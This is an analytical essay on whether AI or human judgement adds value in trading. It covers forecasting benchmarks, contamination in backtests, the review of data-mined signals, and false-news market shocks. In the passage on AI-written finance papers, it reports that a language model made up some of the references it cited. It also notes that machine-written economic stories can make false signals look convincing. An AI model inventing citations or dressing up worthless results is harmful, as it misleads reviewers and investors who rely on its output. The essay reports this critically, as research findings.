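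AI forecasters have improved since then. In March 2026 superforecasters still led ForecastBench in every category, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Four months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up. Half of the test is dataset questions, which software generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half is market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. A system from the startup Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

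However, the superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024. The institute compares those results with today's AI using a statistical adjustment that grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone, rather than in teams as they normally do, and updated their forecasts little. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is reasonable.

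### Contests with people taking part

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has people and AI answer new questions in the same season, which avoids relying on the old baseline. From January to April 2026, ten of its professional forecasters competed with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions (63 yes-or-no, 27 numeric and nine multiple-choice). Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals won by 1.25 points per question, with a confidence interval that included zero. The professionals had won by 20 points per question a year earlier.

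The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave it 60%, a gap of 20 points means the bots gave it about 49%, and a gap of 1.25 points means they gave it 59.3%. The bots had almost closed the gap. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a cruise ship. According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

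The cup's winner may have won partly through luck, and the human entrants were not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. The questions also resolved within four months, so the results are relevant to a fund that holds positions for weeks, but they are little evidence of how well people or models can forecast a new government's effect on an economy over five years.

Cost and speed may matter more to a trading firm than a small difference in accuracy. A forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and needs ten minutes. A fund can therefore ask for forecasts on hundreds of laws, elections and court cases and update them every day, which no committee of people could do.

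### Matching experts is not the same as beating the market

A fund makes money from a forecast only if the forecast is better than the one already in the price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the market price they had been given. None reliably did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so, so this test shows no clear advantage for people or AI.

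Some models may just repeat the price they are given. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Such a model can score well in a contest and still be useless to a trader, who already knows the price.

The best evidence for human skill comes from forecasts of Federal Reserve decisions. Superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures prices in predicting the Fed's interest-rate decisions in 2024 and 2025, according to a *Financial Times* analysis quoted in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*. In another test, the newspaper compared them with an AI system, which only matched the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, compared with the low 90s for the market and less than 90% for the AI.

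The record is short, however, because the Federal Reserve holds only eight scheduled meetings a year. Assigning 100% instead of 92% to the correct outcome of a meeting improves the Brier score for that forecast by 0.0064, while one wrong forecast at 100% would add a full point. Central bankers also signal their intentions in speeches, which makes their decisions easier to predict than surprise tariffs.

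AI forecasters have had some success with real money. FutureSearch's portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi gained 6% on an initial $100,000 between June and September 2026. A developer of Preseen, a rival forecaster, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Someone with no skill making fair bets would have at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that. But if a million people tried, up to 18 could succeed by luck, so one such result is weak evidence of skill.

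Any advantage may not last. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a Preseen founder says hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts, and a founder of the startup Mantic says some of its customers already use them in trading. As more funds buy such forecasts, prices will reflect them sooner.

### Why old shocks make bad tests

Testing a current language model's macro judgement on March 2020 or April 2025 is nearly useless, because the model may recall the outcome from its training data, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in Wang's test on 2022. A model given the news up to 8 April 2025 might buy US shares because its training data included the next day's tariff pause, and the trade would look like excellent judgement. The price-only model in the pairs trade doesn't have this problem, since a firm can train it on data that stop before the test begins.

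Telling a language model to forget an outcome does not work. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses and other research, cites an experiment in which models told to pretend they did not know an outcome still showed a 52% gap in their Brier scores. Hiding names and dates, as Wang did, would offer less protection here, because a model could still recognize an event as unusual as a worldwide tariff announcement followed a week later by a pause.

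Search tools can also reveal the answer to a model. Alur and colleagues give the example of a question asked in mid-2024 about whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December. Even with a filter on publication dates, a search for analysis of the share could return a page updated after the price passed $190. The researchers estimated that 1.65% of search results leaked later information. Removing every forecast that an automatic detector flagged barely changed the Brier score, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But the detector missed 9 of the 25 leaks found in a manual check of 502 results, so some forecasts affected by leaks probably remained.

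A backtest is fair only if the model's training ended before the events and the model sees its sources only as they stood at the right date. Each new model can therefore be tested fairly on fewer past shocks. ForecastBench avoids this problem because it uses questions about events that have not yet happened, which, as Epoch AI notes, rules out contamination from training.

Bridgewater's researchers also ran a live test on 64 market questions that closed in August 2025. Their system scored 0.100 and the market price 0.111, but the difference is too small to be conclusive with so few questions. Without access to search, the AI scored 0.361, worse than answering 50% every time, so most of the skill came from current news rather than what the model remembered from training. To find out whether its own staff add anything, a firm could have them and an AI record probabilities for the same events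 beforehand and then score both, though it would have to wait years for a decent number of major shocks.

### What people may still do better

The strongest remaining case for human analysts is that they may judge the effects of an event better than models. In a test about a year before Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still thought AI was worse at these questions than top superforecasters, though they had no up-to-date measurement. Traders face such questions all the time, and the Elm experiment suggests that people find them hard too.

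Human judgement may also have an edge in forecasts over several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks it still does, although capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) argues that people often rely on judgement because proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can do a week of research in half an hour. Its writer, who works with Preseen, now considers judgement less important than he once did. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and Vatican newsletters for another.

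Private contacts are a more durable advantage. An analyst who talks to officials, lobbyists and company managers can learn that a coalition is about to split before anyone writes it down. The trade-credit experiment showed that such knowledge can improve on a model. But the most valuable tips are often confidential, and trading on them may be illegal. If the analyst may lawfully use the information, the firm can also give it to the AI, so the analyst contributes by gathering it, but not necessarily by weighing it.

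How much risk to take depends on the investor's obligations as well as the forecast. A pension fund that must pay its members next month and an endowment with no payments due for ten years should respond differently to the same 20% chance of war. Somebody has to decide what loss is acceptable and answer to the clients for it. That person can make most of the decision before the shock, by limiting positions or requiring more cash to be held when uncertainty rises.

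There is little evidence that anyone forecasts unprecedented events well. People can reason from analogies, but they may choose a bad one, and an AI can produce analogies too. It is often sensible to hold smaller positions until the situation becomes clearer. A supervisor who notices that the model's assumptions have failed can do this without predicting what happens next. In the coal example, the supervisor would only need to know that the tax had passed and that all the model's data came from before it.

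## Does asking for an economic reason weed out false signals?

A supervisor who hears about a coal tax can stop a signal that used to work, but many signals never worked and only looked good on past data. Investment committees try to catch these before trading starts by asking for an economic reason, as Man Group's committee does with AlphaGPT's signals.

Asking for an economic reason helps only if real signals come with convincing reasons more often than false ones do. There is little sign of that among signals published in finance journals, which have held up about as well on later data as signals that a computer picked out of company accounts without any explanation. Economic reasoning seems to help more earlier, when people choose which data to search and predict which way a signal should point.

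### The best of 1,000 worthless signals

Suppose a firm backtests 1,000 signals, none of which predicts anything. Each signal's t-statistic is then a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. About 50 will pass the usual hurdle of 1.96 in either direction, and the best will have a t-statistic of about 3.2 on average. With ten years of data, that corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 3.2/√10, or about 1.0. Many funds would be glad to have such a strategy, but its expected profit is zero before trading costs and negative after them.

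With a million worthless signals, the best one's average t-statistic rises to about 4.9 and its Sharpe ratio to 1.5. A program can easily search that many formulas, but nobody can produce more market history to check them on. In a debate covered by Risk.net in *Quants warn over flaws in machine learning predictions*, David Jessop of the bank UBS said that the market provides only one sample, whereas a computer can play the board game Go against itself as often as it likes.

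### Statistical defences

One defence is to raise the statistical threshold for accepting a signal. Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued in 2016 that new return predictors should need t-statistics well above 1.96, as Liu, Liu and colleagues note in *Can AI Do Financial Research?* (2026). The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to set the threshold, divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. With 1,000 signals and an error rate of 5%, each signal must be significant at the 0.005% level, which requires a t-statistic of 4.06.

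But the correction also rejects most real signals. A signal with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 has an 89% chance of passing the ordinary hurdle after ten years, but only a 19% chance of reaching 4.06. The correction is stricter than necessary when many of the signals are variants of one idea, because they then amount to far fewer than 1,000 separate tests.

The deflated Sharpe ratio, devised by David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado, starts from the best ratio that luck would produce. If N worthless strategies have Sharpe ratios with a standard deviation of σ, the best of them will have an expected ratio of

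S₀ = σM

where M is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. For 1,000 strategies and ten years of data, M is 3.24, σ is 1/√10 and S₀ is about 1.0. The method then compares the winner's measured ratio S with this benchmark:

D = Φ[(S − S₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − gS + (k − 1)S²/4)]

T is the number of returns, and S and S₀ are ratios per period instead of per year. Φ converts the result into a probability. The skewness g is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis k rises with the frequency of extreme returns. D is the chance that a strategy whose true ratio was S₀ would have had a lower measured ratio than the winner.

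A strategy with an annual ratio of 1.3 and bell-shaped monthly returns gets a D of 80%, short of the 95% that researchers usually want. With a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, which are typical of a strategy with steady gains and occasional heavy losses, D falls to 76%. The calculation depends on an accurate count of the strategies tried, and researchers who forget to count the 900 versions they abandoned will set S₀ far too low.

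Firms can also hold back some data and test a signal on it once. A worthless signal has an expected t-statistic of zero on the new data, however good it looked before. But if a team keeps testing revised versions of a worthless signal on the same data, one will pass by luck after 40 attempts on average, because each has a 2.5% chance of reaching the required t-statistic of 1.96 in the profitable direction. Good signals can also fail when the test period is short. A signal with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has only about a 14% chance of reaching 1.96 in three years.

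Predictors published in journals still need these checks. In 2020, Hou and colleagues tried to replicate 452 of them using uniform methods that reduced the influence of tiny companies. Liu and colleagues report that 65% failed, and that 82% failed after a correction for multiple testing.

### The case for asking why

None of these tests uses any knowledge of economics, so they treat a signal built on company profits the same as one built on ticker symbols. Most investors would find the first more believable, even if both had a t-statistic of 3. A reviewer who asks for an economic rationale is trying to use that difference in believability.

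In their 2019 backtesting protocol for machine-learning strategies, Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz ask researchers to state the economic rationale for a signal before testing it. The order matters because people can explain almost any result once they have seen it. Writing the reason down first also reduces the number of signals tested and commits the researcher to the direction of the effect.

Some reasons also imply that a signal will last. If a group of shares earns more because it does badly in recessions, investors may keep demanding the extra return even when everyone knows about the pattern. If the shares earn more because investors overlook something in the accounts, the extra return should shrink once enough funds notice. John Cochrane's textbook on asset pricing therefore calls understanding the economic sources of risk "the best hope" for finding predictors that hold up on new data.

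Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, turn this hope into a condition that researchers can test. A signal's average return in the backtest is its true expected return plus luck. On later data the luck averages out to zero, and the true return may itself have changed. The decay is therefore

decay = luck in the backtest + fall in the true return

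Suppose a signal earned 1% a month in the backtest, of which 0.3 percentage points were luck, and competition later cuts its true return from 0.7% to 0.5%. The signal has then lost half its apparent return. Signals with a good economic rationale should owe less to luck, have more stable returns, or both.

### Reviewing a signal step by step

Take a signal that bets against companies whose inventories are growing fast. A careful review might go as follows.

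1. Before any test, the researcher writes down the reason and the expected direction. Unsold goods often lead to price cuts and lower profits, and investors may be slow to react, so the shares should do worse than others.
2. The reviewer checks how many versions the researcher tried, and whether each figure was public when the simulated trade took place. Annual accounts come out months after the year they cover, so Chen and colleagues wait six months before using them.
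3. The researcher tests other predictions that follow from the reason. If investors overlook inventories, the effect should be stronger in companies that few analysts follow, and many of the losses should come on days when companies report their earnings.
4. If a machine-learning model uses inventories along with many other inputs, the reviewer checks which of them drive its predictions.
5. The committee approves the signal, rejects it or allows it a small position, and records why.

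SHAP values are a common tool for the fourth step. They measure how much the prediction changes when an input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose the model predicts that the average share will return 0.5% next month. It predicts 0.2% for a particular share given only the company's inventory growth, 0.6% given only the share's recent return, and 0.1% given both. Inventory growth lowers the prediction by 0.3 points when it is added first and by 0.5 when it is added second, so its SHAP value is −0.4. The recent return raises the prediction by 0.1 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.1 when it is added second, so its SHAP value is zero, even though it affects the prediction in both cases.

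The SHAP values always add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, here −0.4. They describe the model rather than the market, so a model fitted to pure noise has values just as tidy as a good model's. They are most useful for catching mistakes, such as heavy reliance on a figure that was not yet public. When two inputs move together, as inventories and total assets often do, the split between them can be fairly arbitrary, and a reviewer may explain the wrong one.

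*Human-AI Synergy in Statistical Arbitrage* scores the studies it reviews from 0 to 2 on each of five criteria, one of which is interpretability and economic rationale. Scoring studies this way assumes that a clear rationale is a sign of reliability, which is what needs to be tested.

### How good does the reviewer have to be?

Suppose 5% of 1,000 candidate signals are real, and the statistical test passes 80% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. On average, 40 real signals and 47.5 false ones pass, so 46% of the signals that pass are real. The table shows what happens with two different reviewers, and with two changes to the test that require no reviewer.

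| Method | Real signals left | False signals left | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test alone | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Reviewer passes 90% of real and 60% of false survivors | 36 | 28.5 | 56% |
| Reviewer passes 90% of both | 36 | 42.8 | 46% |
| No reviewer, hurdle raised from 1.96 to 2.22 | 36 | 25.2 | 59% |
| No reviewer, correct direction predicted in advance | 40 | 23.8 | 63% |

Passing review multiplies the odds that a signal is real by the pass rate for real signals divided by the pass rate for false ones. For the better reviewer, that ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. The other reviewer's ratio is 1, so that review leaves the odds unchanged and the firm loses four real signals.

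Raising the hurdle a little works slightly better than even the better reviewer, because it keeps the same number of real signals and fewer false ones. This calculation assumes that all the real signals are equally strong. A firm can do both, but a committee that meets every week should have to do better than a higher hurdle, which is free.

Predicting the direction works even better. It halves the number of false signals, because a worthless signal is equally likely to point either way. The 63% assumes that the researcher always predicts the direction of a real signal correctly. A researcher who is right 90% of the time gets 60%, and one who guesses is back at 46%. Knowledge of economics therefore helps here, and the firm can measure it by counting correct predictions.

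Reviewers can also be too strict. Jessop described a study of two million generated factors, of which about 14 remained significant after adjustment. He said a fundamental investor would not have bought any of them, and he saw this as a problem with machine learning. Rejecting all 14 would forgo profits if some were real, and only later returns could show whether they were or had all survived by luck.

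### Published reasons against mined ratios

Chen and colleagues checked whether signals that had passed peer review beat signals with no economic reason behind them. They built 29,315 ratios from 242 variables, almost all items in company accounts. Each ratio was either one variable divided by another, or the change in one variable divided by an earlier value of another. For each ratio, a simulated strategy ranked companies, bought shares in the tenth at one end of the ranking and bet against the tenth at the other.

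For each of about 200 published predictors, they selected every mined strategy with a t-statistic above 2 in the years the original paper studied. About 6,000 typically passed. The researchers rescaled all the strategies to earn 1% a month in those years. Afterwards, the published predictors earned 0.53% a month and the mined ones 0.51%.

Data mining found many of the same ideas as the professors, often much earlier. Using only data from 1963 to 1980, it picked out inventory growth, which the study traces to a 2002 paper. Strategies that bet against inventory growth earned 0.66% a month in that period and 22% more from 1981 to 2004. After 2004 they earned only about a fifth of the original return. Profits shrank even though the economic reason for the signal was as plausible in 2010 as in 1990.

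A risk-based explanation did not help either. One version of the study sorted 173 published predictors by the explanation in the original paper, which was investors' mistakes for 105, risk for 34, and not clearly either for the other 34. The risk-based predictors lost about 66% of their return, compared with 43% for the rest. The 23-point difference is only marginally significant because there were so few risk-based predictors, but it is in the opposite direction from what Cochrane hoped.

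Predictors backed by more rigorous mathematical models also tended to do worse. A strategy based on companies' property holdings, which came with a detailed model of the economy, earned 0.01% a month between 2005 and 2022. Predictors with no clear explanation did slightly better than mined signals. Several of them use past share returns, which the mined ratios left out, so their advantage may come from that data.

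On average, even famous signals did no better than mined ones. Trading on the ratio of a company's book value to its market value, perhaps the best-known signal, earned 0.96% a month from 1963 to 1990 and 0.62% afterwards. The return on the 171 mined signals with a similar early record fell from 0.83% to 0.69%. Momentum, which involves buying shares that have recently risen, did beat its mined counterparts, earning 0.66% against 0.48%.

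### Where a reason did matter

Mining did fail on one kind of data, ticker symbols. Chen and colleagues, following a suggestion by Harvey, formed 3,160 strategies from the first three letters of companies' tickers. Those with high t-statistics earned roughly nothing afterwards.

The difference lies in how many real signals there were to find. If all 29,315 accounting ratios had been worthless, about 1,330 would have passed by luck. About 6,000 passed, so most of those that passed probably had some real predictive power. The ticker strategies presumably had none. Anyone with a basic knowledge of business would search the accounts before the ticker symbols, so much of the value of human judgement came from choosing which data to mine.

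For the same reason, mining on a larger scale need not make the average survivor worse. In the example with 1,000 candidates, doubling the number would double both the real and the false survivors, so 46% would still be real. Larger-scale mining becomes a problem when a firm trades only the single best result, or when it runs out of sensible data and moves on to something like ticker symbols.

### Objections to the comparison

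Many of the published reasons were probably added after the researchers had found the pattern. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) write in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* that reviewers and editors often insist on an economic story for a pattern already found. The comparison is therefore a good test of reasons added afterwards, but only weak evidence against rationale-first review, where reasons are written down in advance.

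Publication may also have lowered the returns of the journals' signals. If investors read about a signal and trade on it, its return falls, but they may not notice an obscure mined ratio, so the published signals could have been better to begin with and still ended up with similar returns. Chen and colleagues concede in the conclusion of a recent version, quoted by the blogger himaginary (2026) in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, that they can't separate the effect of publication from that of technological change. A typical strategy's monthly return has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so its five-year average has a standard error of 0.45 points, which is too large to tell when the return began to decay.

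The predictors come from papers published between 1973 and 2016, and research practice may have improved since then. The study also tests each signal separately, whereas funds combine many. The returns exclude trading costs, which would lower returns for both groups and matter a great deal to a fund. Many of the strategies hold equal amounts of every share, however small the company. When positions are proportional to company size, the mined signals with the strongest records lose about 60% of their return in the following year.

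A trading firm still has little reason to think its own committee does better than the journals. Peer review takes about five years on average and involves professors at leading universities, while an investment committee may spend only an afternoon. The firm does have its own money at risk and no need to publish, which may make it more honest about weak results. But it can't tell whether that honesty improves its decisions unless it keeps a record of the signals it rejected.

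### When a language model writes the reason

Coming up with a good economic story for a signal used to take time and expertise, and the effort may have discouraged people from defending weak signals. Novy-Marx and Velikov showed how easy such stories have become to produce. They started with 31,460 accounting signals, removed duplicates and those with too little data, and tested the remaining 17,074. In the simplest test, 7,102 were significant. Only 183 remained significant after they applied stricter portfolio rules and adjusted for six well-known sources of return, and 96 of those passed a final comparison with more than 200 published predictors.

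A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then gave each signal an academic-sounding name. Another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote three complete papers about each signal, each with a different economic explanation, for a total of 288. The instructions set aside 300 words for the hypothesis and asked for references to earlier research. The model made up some of those references. *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, an article from Velikov's university, Penn State, calls the papers nearly indistinguishable from those written by people.

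The published version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), reduces the number of signals to 95. According to a summary on Velikov's website, each signal now has four papers. One attributes the signal to the slow spread of information, one to how companies produce and one to how people consume. For the fourth, the model is free to choose the explanation. How long a fund should expect the profit to last can differ considerably depending on the explanation.

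In the earlier example, the better reviewer passed 90% of real signals and 60% of false ones. If a language model finds a convincing story for half of the signals this reviewer would have rejected, the pass rates rise to 95% and 80%, and the share of real signals among those that pass falls from 56% to 50%. If it finds one for every rejected signal, they all pass and the share falls to 46%, the same as with no review.

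However, the 96 signals had already passed demanding tests, so the experiment did not measure how well models explain worthless ones. A firm could test this by mixing decoys, each with a machine-written reason, into the signals its committee reviews. Some decoys could be random, and others could be known signals with the direction reversed. With 100 decoys, the firm could estimate to within about ten percentage points how often its reviewers approve a false signal. If reviewers find the reason for buying companies with growing inventories as convincing as the reason for betting against them, the reasons do not help them tell real signals from false ones.

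Novy-Marx and Velikov do not object to every explanation that comes after the data. Newton, in the familiar story, saw the apple fall before he had a theory of gravity. People accepted his theory because it also predicted the motion of the planets. In the third step of the review, the reason for a trading signal must likewise predict something the researcher has not yet looked at. Language models can write such predictions too, but the data can still prove the predictions wrong.

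### An agent that gives its reason first

Liu and colleagues built a system that follows the order in Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz's protocol. They give an AI agent a pair of themes, such as profitability and investment, along with 66 accounting variables and 24 operations for combining them. For each signal, the agent writes a formula, the expected direction and an economic mechanism before it sees any result. Fixed software then runs the test and returns the outcome, which the agent uses to revise its next proposals.

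Over seven rounds and eight pairs of themes, the agent proposed 280 signals. Of these, 159 were significant in the direction it had predicted, compared with about seven expected by luck alone. The first round is the cleanest test because the agent had not yet received any feedback, and 44% of its proposals passed. That rate is high, but the language model's training data probably described many similar signals, so the agent's reasons may have come partly from earlier results.

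By the sixth round the pass rate had reached 78%. The agent gave each of these later reasons before running its test, but it had already learned a lot about the data because every round used the same history from 1963 to 2024. In one case, the agent proposed that companies with more profit per dollar of research spending would have higher returns. The test showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. The agent then decided that the amount of research spending mattered more and built a successful signal around that. A good researcher might make the same change, but so might someone fitting an explanation to the results.

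The researchers acknowledge this problem and put more weight on the tests that followed. Only 38 signals still had predictive power of their own when tested against one another, and 17 of those declined significantly over time. About six to nine survived the strictest checks, which included corrections for multiple testing and comparisons with 209 published predictors. All 280 proposals had come with an economic mechanism, so having one could not separate the survivors from the rest, as the statistical tests did.

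People contributed before the search began, by choosing the data, the themes and the tests. In Man Group's AlphaGPT, an AI agent also checks the economic reasoning. A language model may readily approve the kind of story that language models write, so it would make sense to test that agent with the same decoys as the human committee. The six to nine survivors came from a search that used all the data up to 2024, so only returns from later years can provide a fresh test of them.

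## Can people catch false news before models trade on it?

A model that trades on news can lose money on false news even if its signal has a good economic rationale. Lei's review claims that people can use background knowledge to tell real information from false, but to prevent a loss they have to do so before the model trades. In four cases of false news between 2013 and 2026, public corrections took about five to 25 minutes. In at least three, the price had moved furthest before the correction.

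### From a headline to an order

Suppose a newswire reports that an engineering company has won a large contract. Software identifies the company and the type of event, and checks that the news isn't a repeat. It then scores the report, for example from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. If shares rose by 0.6% on average after past reports with a similar score, and trading costs 0.1%, the expected profit is 0.5%. The software chooses a position size and sends the order, all in well under a second.

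Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters tag their articles so that trading algorithms can process them (Fortune, 2013). Media firms have used such feeds since 2006, according to The Week's *The AP Twitter hack*, and services that scan social media also factor in a source's reputation and a post's location. A language model can process untagged text, which helps with unusual events but usually takes longer.

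None of these steps tests whether the report is true. A firm can add five kinds of check before the order goes out:

- A source list limits which newswires and accounts can trigger a trade.
- A second-source rule holds the order until another outlet reports the same thing. It helps only if that outlet has evidence of its own.
- A size limit caps the position that a single report can open. It works even if nobody suspects the report.
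- A delay holds the order for a fixed time so that a denial can arrive first.
- A human query sends unusual reports to a person, who can look up the original statement or call the company.

### The hacked Associated Press account, 2013

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). The fall took only a couple of minutes and cut the value of the S&P 500 by $136.5 billion, according to a Reuters estimate reported by KQED.

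The Associated Press announced at 1:12 p.m. that the post was false (Associated Press, 2013). The Dow had recovered all its losses by 1:18, according to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*.

Many observers blamed algorithms. Gambini (2015), in *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic*, reports that people identified the crash as a computer-based event because it happened so fast. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) also describes high-frequency trading as a suspected cause, but argues that one tweet could not have caused the crash without wider network effects. Neither account identifies who sent the first orders. A frightened person can also sell within seconds, and one consultant quoted by Dawn blamed investors for trading too quickly and without thinking.

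Two automatic checks could have helped. The false message never appeared on the agency's own newswire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*, so a program that also required the news to appear there would not have traded. Dataminr, which scans tweets for clients, also sent a second alert that the report might be wrong. The Week reports that it did so before the agency announced the hack.

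### The Pentagon image, 2023

On 22 May 2023, Twitter users shared a picture, probably made with AI, that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon. Two of the tweets went out at 10:09 a.m., according to Science Times (2023). Snopes, citing Insider, reports that the US stock market was down 0.26% four minutes after one prominent user's tweet. At its lowest, the S&P 500 was down about 0.3%, while gold and US government bonds briefly rose.

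PolitiFact found that one user who had posted the picture wrote 11 minutes later that there seemed to be no evidence of an attack. The local fire department denied the explosion just before 10:30. The dip lasted only a few minutes, according to The New Arab, so prices had probably recovered before the official denial.

It is unclear whether people or algorithms traded first. An Associated Press story in the Dumas Clarion reports that accounts and websites popular with day traders repeated the claim, which suggests some sellers were people. The fall was small enough that part of it may have had other causes.

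A source list would have worked well here, because the earliest tweet that the news agency AFP found came from an account that had spread disinformation before. But the list has to identify accounts by more than their names and verification badges, since one account with a badge falsely implied it belonged to Bloomberg News.

### The tariff pause, 2025

The false report of 7 April 2025 moved prices much further, because investors were desperate for relief after the tariff announcement five days earlier. The times below come from Czopek's *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (2025) and CNN's *How Actual 'Fake News' on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025).

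- 8:30 a.m.: A Fox News host asks Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, about a 90-day pause in tariffs. Hassett answers that the president will decide.
- 10:09: Share prices start to climb.
- 10:11: An anonymous X user with about 700 followers, posting as Hammer Capital, attributes to Hassett the claim that Trump is considering a pause for every country except China.
- 10:13: Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous account with about 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, repeats the claim.
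- 10:14: The market news site ForexLive warns that the source is unclear.
- 10:15: Presenters on the business channel CNBC read the headline on air.
- 10:19: Reuters sends an alert that cites CNBC.
- 10:33: A CNBC reporter relays a denial from the White House press secretary.
- 12:28 p.m.: Reuters withdraws its alert.

The S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 and had lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

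Prices began to rise two minutes before the first known post, so algorithms that scan X probably did not start the rally by reacting to it. Hammer Capital later claimed that trading desks had begun sending out the headline at 10:09. If so, people may have traded first, but the origin of the headline is still unknown.

Requiring a second source could have made things worse. By 10:19 a program could have counted X, CNBC and Reuters as three sources, although Reuters was relying on CNBC and CNBC had not traced the claim. The program would then have bought close to the peak. A more useful check was to look up Hassett's interview, which had aired more than an hour and a half earlier. A person could do that in a few minutes, or a language model with a transcript in seconds.

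Knowledge of politics would not have been enough. Two days after the false report, Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries except China. Anyone who thought a pause was likely was right, but could still have lost money by buying on the report.

### The tanker escort, 2026

On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, US energy secretary Chris Wright posted that the US Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil exports. US crude oil fell to $76.73 a barrel, 19% below the previous day's price, according to *Deleted Tweet by U.S. Energy Secretary Triggers Market Turmoil* (The Financial News, 2026). *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one oil fund lost $84 million in market value in ten minutes.

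No escort had taken place. Jennifer Griffin, a Fox News correspondent with military sources, publicly contradicted the post, according to Mediaite's *Trump Energy Secretary Deletes Post Claiming Navy Escorted Oil Tanker*, and the White House press secretary later confirmed it was wrong. Most reports say Wright deleted the post within minutes, but investingLive's *US Energy Sec removes video saying the US Navy escorted a tanker* (2026) puts the delay at about 25 minutes. It also reports that the price soon recovered most of the loss the post had caused. Oil had been falling before the post and still closed down 12%, so the false news explains only part of the 19% fall.

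A list of trusted sources would not have stopped a trade, because the post came from the responsible official's real account. Bloomberg also reported the escort at first, relying on the post. Ship-tracking data would have been a poor second source, since most of the oil still crossing the strait was on tankers that had switched off their transponders. According to Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026), the department blamed a wrongly captioned video, and Wright promised to review its posts personally. Such a review could catch errors like this before traders see them.

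Approved distributors can also carry false news. GlobeNewswire, a press-release service approved by Britain's financial regulator, carried two false notices that Scottish Mortgage Investment Trust was about to liquidate its £21.9 billion portfolio. The London Stock Exchange's website displayed them automatically, without anyone checking them first, according to UA.News' *Лондонская биржа удалила ложные сообщения о ликвидации фонда*, which cites City A.M. The trust's share price did not react, so a false report does not always move the market, even when it appears on an official-looking site.

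### Minutes to move, minutes to verify

| Case | Largest move | Time to largest move | Time to public correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House explosions, 2013 | Dow −1% | About 2 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| Pentagon image, 2023 | S&P 500 −0.3% | A few minutes | About 20 minutes |
| Tariff pause, 2025 | S&P 500 +$2.4 trillion | About 10 minutes | About 24 minutes |
| Tanker escort, 2026 | Oil −19% on the day, partly before the post | Unclear | Up to about 25 minutes |

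The first orders may have gone out within seconds, but most of each price move took minutes. A person would have had time to place an order, but usually not to verify the report.

People can question a report sooner than they can disprove it. ForexLive's warning in 2025 came 19 minutes before the denial. When the warning appeared, a firm that had already bought shares could have stopped buying or sold some of them, without knowing whether the report was true. People can therefore limit the damage even when they are too late to prevent the first trade.

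### When waiting pays

The rule for stopping a model also works for waiting. Let q be the share of reports that are false, c the profit lost by waiting when a report is true, and l the average loss avoided by waiting when it is false. Waiting beats trading at once when

q > c / (c + l)

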